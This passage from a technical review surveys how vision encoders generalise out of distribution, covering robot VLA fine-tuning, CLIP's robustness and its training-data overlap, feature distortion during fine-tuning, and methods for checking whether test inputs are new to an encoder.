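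In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. A linear classifier trained on its visual features recognised ImageNet categories with 79.9% accuracy before fine-tuning and 77.5% afterwards. This drop is much smaller than the depth test suggests, though OpenVLA had already been through its main robot training before this fine-tuning. When the team added a loss term that kept the model's features close to those of a frozen vision model, accuracy rose to 82.1%. Robot success rose from 54% to 60%, averaged over 13 tests with changed objects, textures, instructions or starting positions.

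The alignment loss worked better on the middle layers of the language model than on the visual encoder's own output. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage is in the later layers, where vision and language combine. That inference is uncertain, because in the networks that Lee and colleagues damaged on purpose, retraining one part could compensate for a fault in another. Gradients from a loss on the middle layers also pass back through the encoder and change it.

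Other tests measure the whole model and provide even less evidence about the encoder. According to *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL only on robot data lowered its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random answers would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have encoded the objects correctly.

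### Conflicting results from frozen encoders

If robot training damages the encoder, freezing it should help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with two small VLAs in *MAPS*, and Kachaev and colleagues tried it with OpenVLA. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports the effect of freezing on three models in SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to match real robot set-ups.

| Source and test | Encoder trained | Encoder frozen |
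|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, new scenes and objects in SimplerEnv | 8.9% | 15.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, new household tasks in LIBERO | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Kachaev and colleagues, average of 13 shifted tests | 54% | 2% |
| *VLM4VLA*, SimplerEnv, range of three models | 47–55% | 13–26% |

Freezing the encoder helped in only one of these comparisons. *VLM4VLA* suggests that encoders trained on web images fit robot scenes poorly and need to adapt. The 2% in the third row is so low that the policy probably never learned the task, in which case the result is not evidence about generalisation.

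Huang and colleagues found that a partial freeze worked better. Their model also combines DINOv2 and SigLIP. Its success rate on the shifted SimplerEnv tests was 33.6% with only DINOv2 frozen and 29.7% with only SigLIP frozen. A partial freeze may work better because the model needs one encoder that keeps its general abilities and another that can adapt to the robot's scenes. On LIBERO, however, neither version scored above 3% on the new tasks.

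MAPS limits how far each part of the model can move from its original weights. The limit is strictest in the visual encoders and gradually disappears towards the end of the language model. On the shifted SimplerEnv tests, MAPS raised the small model's success rate from 8.9% to 35.8%. It raised a larger model's success rate from 8.7% to 17.1% but left it at 23% on familiar tasks, so the larger model benefited only in unfamiliar conditions.

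The small model was also tested on a real robot arm, with 40 attempts in each condition. MAPS raised success from 22.5% to 52.5% on changed tasks, such as grasping a different drink can, but also from 40% to 72.5% on the original tasks. The gains are similar, so much of the improvement may come from learning the original tasks better.

### Information that the policy cannot use

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted only the visual side of a recent VLA, π0.5, and kept its policy fixed. Without adaptation, the model succeeded in 93% to 96% of simulated attempts with new lighting, textures or image noise, but in only 48.5% with new camera positions.

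Their simplest method rescales and shifts each dimension of the encoder's output $F$:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each dimension has its own multiplier. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each contain 2,048 numbers and are the same for every image. The team trained them on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint.

| Adaptation | Trained parameters | Success with new cameras |
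|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% |
| Rescaled encoder output | 4,096 | 87.1% |
| Small updates inside the encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| Updates throughout the model | 467 million | 90.3% |

The success of rescaling shows a mismatch between the encoder's codes and the policy, but not which of them is at fault. Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the visual representation. However, rescaling cannot restore information that the encoder has lost, so the original codes must have contained most of what the task needed. We could also treat the rescaling as the first step of a new policy, with the encoder unchanged.

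Part of the gain may also come from the robot's second camera, which is mounted on its wrist. If the new viewpoints affect only the fixed camera, suppressing some of its misleading features could make the policy rely more on the wrist camera.

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in π0, an earlier model. They trained it on ten tasks in sequence, replaying some old examples to prevent forgetting, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. As the model learned later tasks, its success rate on the original versions of earlier tasks hardly fell, but its success rate on altered versions fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points, depending on the set. Each altered version had one of seven changes, such as new lighting or object layouts.

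They then trained linear predictors to locate the object the robot was handling, using features from two later stages, where the model combines images with language and where it produces actions. Predictors trained on familiar scenes usually failed on changed ones, with a median $R^2$ of −1.32 at the first of these stages, which is worse than always guessing the average position. Predictors trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases.

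The joint sensors do not reveal where an object is, at least until the robot holds it. The visual encoder must therefore have preserved information about the object's position in a form that the old predictors could not use. In the terms of Galstyan and colleagues, this is misalignment. The encoder's output also changed little during the later training, and by nearly the same amount for familiar and changed scenes. But stable output is not necessarily correct, and Ruiz and colleagues studied one model with a single training run.

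### Changes that happen together

Robot tests often change more than the images. A physical robot's camera, motors and friction differ from those in the simulator, so even a perfect encoder might not prevent failure. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a new laptop had a stiffer or looser hinge as well as a different appearance, and a raised block required a different movement. In the π0 experiments, the most damaging of the seven changes was to the robot's starting position, which alters the policy's task as well as the view.

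If the policies in two versions of a model produce slightly different movements, the encoders will also receive different images after a few frames. Comparing their codes would then mix changes in the encoder with changes in the scene. Ruiz and colleagues avoided this by recording fixed sequences of images and giving the same frames to every version when they measured how much the codes had changed.

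A researcher could separate failures of vision from failures of control by training a second policy on the objects' true positions and running it under the same physical changes. If that policy succeeds where the image-based policy fails, the images or their codes are responsible. Träuble and colleagues did not make this comparison on the real robot, but their transfer score on real photographs, which involves no motors or friction, predicted which policies would reach the real cube. Differences between encoders therefore mattered on the physical robot, although the score does not show how many of the remaining failures came from the change in physics.

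## Large pretrained encoders: are the test inputs really new to them?

Träuble and colleagues knew every colour in their encoders' training data, so they could tell OOD1 from OOD2. Nobody can list everything that an encoder has seen in hundreds of millions of web images. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on such an encoder's codes for photographs, then tests it on pencil sketches. The sketches are new to the classifier, but if the encoder's training data included millions of sketches, the test is closer to OOD1, and a high score is weak evidence that the encoder can handle unfamiliar images. The same doubt applies to the pretrained encoders that did well on the animal scenes of Brady and colleagues, and to those used in recent robots.

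Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images. Its contrastive loss moves each image's code closer to the code of its own caption and further from the codes of other captions. To classify an image, a program compares the image's code with the codes of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task, as the phrase codes replace a trained predictor.

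CLIP also lost much less accuracy than earlier models on shifted versions of ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP loses about 6. Other versions contain black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) or paintings, toys and other renditions of objects (ImageNet-R). Researchers designed these tests to differ from ImageNet, but their images may not differ much from the 400 million that CLIP trained on.

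### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the phrases used at test time and the contrastive loss. More accurate models usually do better on shifted tests too, so they measured effective robustness,

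$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy we would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. However, even with its best captions, the small CLIP model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

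A comparison on 15 million other Flickr images is more convincing. CLIP trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted tests. A second model learned from the images alone, then trained as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the test phrases did not explain CLIP's robustness, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no robustness.

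The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. But these experiments do not show whether CLIP benefits from variety in general or from training on images like those in the tests.

### Near copies and whole styles

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for test images in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

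To find out how much these matches matter, the team retrained CLIP without them. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ordinary ImageNet model of similar general accuracy would score about 14%. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

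However, many other sketches remained in the training data. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's broadest pruning were renditions.

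Sorting the images yielded 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. The team also cleaned the test sets, many of which contained images of the wrong kind. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned tests after training on sets of equal size.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
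| Natural photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The relative loss hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so it does not seem to disappear with scale, at least in this range.

The two studies are compatible because they removed different things. After the first removal, a test sketch was a new image in a familiar style, but after the second, the style was almost absent. The classifier for natural images was right about 98% of the time on the validation images and 95% on a separate test sample, so a million or more of the 57 million images may not be natural photographs. Accuracy on a completely absent style could therefore be below 17.8%.

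Still, 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so CLIP generalises to renditions to some extent. Training on more natural photographs also reduced the number of training renditions a model needed to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

### Familiar styles with unfamiliar objects

Between a familiar image and an entirely new style is the case of a dog sketch when the encoder has trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with mixtures of photographs and five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the size of the training set roughly constant and always tested on the same classes. Here are the results for sketches:

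| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 27.1% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
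| The four other styles, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in the other four styles, but no sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the test classes. The best mixture without sketches of the test classes closed about 70%. Training on the exact combination of class and style therefore still matters, but the encoder can learn a good deal from related images.

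Training on sketches of other possible answers did not help, and Kempf and colleagues suspect a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a few classes, a model can learn that any sketch belongs to one of them. Sketches of unrelated objects do not encourage this mistake, but they came from a different dataset, so their style may also have contributed to the gain.

CLIP clearly failed to generalise to doodles of new classes. Even with all the other styles in training, it classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when it had trained on doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% for classes whose doodles it had not seen. Kempf and colleagues suspected that captions naming the style were the cause, so they removed the style words. The final codes of doodles then lay closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was 0.7%, so here too, codes that look well matched can be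 wrong. Inside the network, doodles still activated somewhat different units from other styles.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of recombination explains why accuracy was still high after near copies were removed, since the training data still had photographs of every class and sketches of many other things. This is plausible, though their training sets had at most about 10 million images. They also found CLIP more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures, possibly because captions carry more information than labels. Fang and colleagues found no such benefit from captions, so their role is less settled than that of the images.

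Coverage also played a limited role in a recent comparison of encoders for microscope slides, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026). The leading encoder, Midnight-12k, was trained only on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Its robustness score, expressed as odds, was 2.5 times as high on test slides from that collection as on others. But the odds were also 1.21 times as high for an encoder trained on ordinary images, so the collection's slides were probably easier in general. The median ratio was 1.36 for the nine encoders trained on the collection and 1.26 for the rest. Midnight-12k also led on slides from elsewhere, so its lead did not depend on the overlap, although the overlap increased it.

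### Whether the training objective matters

Even when two encoders' pretraining data cover the test inputs equally well, their training objectives can still affect which information they keep. A supervised encoder needs only enough information to predict the labels. Autoencoders must reconstruct the whole image, and self-supervised encoders must recognise altered copies of it, so both are more likely to keep features that the labels do not require.

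*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) compared one supervised method with four autoencoders and three self-supervised methods. One experiment used two-part images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues. In training, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a plane. At test time the pairings were random, and a linear classifier was used to identify the object in the photograph. Shi and colleagues tested both the original classifier and a new one trained on randomly paired images with the encoder frozen.

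| Encoder | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoders, average | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised, average | 51.3% | 86.1% |

With the original classifier, every method scored close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Retraining the classifier showed that the unsupervised encoders had kept much of the information about the photograph, while the supervised encoder had kept almost none that a linear classifier could use.

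Shi and colleagues found the same ranking on tissue slides and satellite images when they made the hospital or region a strong cue to the label. These results concern misleading cues and do not show that an unsupervised encoder can handle a new style, because the encoders had trained on both digits and photographs, though only in fixed pairs. This may be why Fang and colleagues found little benefit from contrastive training on ImageNet. They tested existing classifiers on natural shifts, while Shi and colleagues trained new ones using labels from the shifted data.

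Supervised encoders that specialise most in their training classes tend to transfer worst. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with many architectures and settings, then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise new classes from their codes. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes often differed widely on the new ones.

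The best warning signs came from the shape of the cloud of codes that each original class forms. The study estimates how many dimensions a random projection of the codes must have for a linear classifier to separate the classes at least half the time:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ the effective dimension of the clouds and $R$ their effective radius. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values make the classes easier to separate. Clouds with a low $D$ are also easier to separate, but a low $D$ predicted poor transfer, as did a low $\Psi$. This may be because flattening the codes of the original classes removes differences needed to tell new classes apart.

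Chou and colleagues then compared two sets of published weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights transferred better for the architectures where they had higher dimension and utility. An engineer can measure both quantities without any data from the new task. The evidence is correlational, though, and the old and new weights differ in many details of training.

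### How fine-tuning can spoil a good encoder

Training on a narrow task can also make a broadly trained encoder more specialised. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear predictor. Full fine-tuning trains the encoder and predictor together, starting from a randomly initialised predictor. LP-FT does linear probing first, then fine-tunes both.

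| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Ten shifted tests, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning was better than linear probing on familiar data but worse on eight of the ten shifted tests. The two exceptions, the CIFAR-10 replica and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the original data.

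In a small example of the mechanism, the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained encoder already outputs exactly that. The encoder is $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the predictor is $vz$, with $v$ starting at 0. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0.

Linear probing learns $v = 1$, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, but the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1. With very small training steps, $v$ and $b_1$ rise together until their product is 1, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then computes $x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$. It makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. LP-FT avoids this because fine-tuning starts at $v = 1$, where the error is already zero.

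Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that in two-layer linear networks, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing outside the training data if the pretrained features are good enough. Pretraining on data that cover both the familiar and the shifted inputs is one way to get such features, so the theory starts from something close to OOD1. Fine-tuning on narrow data can then remove the benefit of that coverage.

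Measurements on real networks fit the theory only partly. On an animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the codes of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, since the codes of shifted images moved nearly as far. LP-FT moved both kinds by only about 0.001. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the shifted test data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

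The effect also appears in recent encoders. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) adapts PE, DINOv3 and MetaCLIP2 to detect AI-generated images, using either a linear probe or LoRA, which adds small trainable updates to a network's weights. On a test with images from the wild, the larger of two LoRA versions lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 63.5% for PE, from 91.4% to 71.8% for DINOv3, and from 93.0% to 88.0% for MetaCLIP2. On another test, the smaller version left DINOv3's accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop depends on the encoder, the test and the size of the update.

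Freezing an encoder is a poor choice when it cannot handle the inputs. In *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), heavy image distortions scattered a frozen encoder's codes, so classes no longer formed clear groups. After LoRA training on distorted images, the groups became compact again. The evidence is a two-dimensional map of 15 classes, and such maps can misrepresent distances. Still, the finding fits Kumar and colleagues' result that fine-tuning can beat linear probing when the pretrained features are weaker.

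Later methods try to adapt an encoder while keeping its general abilities. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Dey and colleagues did to restore robot encoders. For CLIP, this can improve accuracy under shift while keeping the gains on familiar data, and it adds no computation at test time. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) keeps CLIP's contrastive loss during fine-tuning instead of switching to a classification loss. This consistently outperformed more complicated methods, though the paper does not settle why. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) penalises changes in the codes across clean, shifted and deliberately altered images. When fine-tuned on ImageNet, its CLIP models gained 10.8% in accuracy on familiar images and kept 57.0% accuracy on shifted ones.

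In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Accuracy on familiar data was the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted data, and they found no pair where more accurate models did systematically worse under shift. But the relation varied greatly between pairs, so accuracy on familiar data may not reveal which adapted model is best under shift.

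Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find such cases. They froze encoders trained on the Camelyon17 hospital slides and trained linear classifiers on the codes for one to ten epochs. For most encoders, accuracy at an unseen hospital fell as accuracy on familiar slides rose. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the encoders and kept only the ten-epoch classifiers, which may explain why Wenzel and colleagues missed it. Freezing the encoder keeps its codes from changing, but the predictor trained on them can still specialise too much.

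### Judging whether an input is new to an encoder

An engineer who has the pretraining data can search it for near neighbours of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this using the cosine similarity between CLIP codes. This search is the most direct check for copies, but developers often keep the data secret, as OpenAI did with CLIP's. The search also relies on an encoder, which may give an unfamiliar image a familiar code and so produce a misleading match. Using a different encoder for the search and checking the matches by eye reduces this risk.

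An image with no near copy in the training set may still resemble what the encoder has seen, because the pruned training set still contained millions of renditions. It therefore helps to search separately for the same image, the same kind of object in the same style, and the style with any object. Even if accuracy is higher on images that are more similar to the training set, the similarity may not be the cause. Typical, easily recognised sketches may have more neighbours on the web, and they could also be easier to classify for an encoder that had never trained on those neighbours.

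Holding out a whole domain gives stronger evidence, because it shows what the encoder can do without the relevant data. But it requires retraining the encoder, which took Mayilvahanan and colleagues several days on four or eight processors even for a small version of CLIP. The result also strictly applies only to the retrained encoder, not the one in use.

The domain also needs a clear boundary. It is hard to say whether a tattoo, or a photograph of a mug with a drawing on it, counts as a sketch. A strict filter removes most doubtful images but also many good ones. The natural-image classifier kept only 44% of the natural photographs in its test sample. The test images need filtering too. The model trained on natural photographs scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets and 17.8% after cleaning.

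Another option is to test on material made after the encoder's data cutoff. This needs no access to the training data and rules out exact copies, provided that the cutoff is known and nobody has updated the encoder since. The date of creation matters more than the date of publication, because newly published images can be copies of old ones. But a recent image is not necessarily unusual, since a photograph of a cat taken next year will probably resemble millions of older ones. Material from a new type of camera, or showing a product that did not exist before the cutoff, is a better test, although its colours, shapes and backgrounds may still be familiar.

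When an encoder's pretraining data are secret, an engineer can run a further check based on the pathology comparison, testing it and several other encoders on two sets of images, one that probably overlaps with the pretraining data and one that probably does not. If an encoder that cannot have trained on either set shows the same difference in accuracy, the overlapping images are simply easier. If the difference is much larger for the original encoder, that suggests pretraining coverage helped it. The control is imperfect because encoders also differ in architecture and in the other images they trained on.

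The task may be new even when the input is familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal or the rules of the task change. An encoder trained on millions of sketches may capture enough detail in a dog sketch to identify the animal but not the artist.
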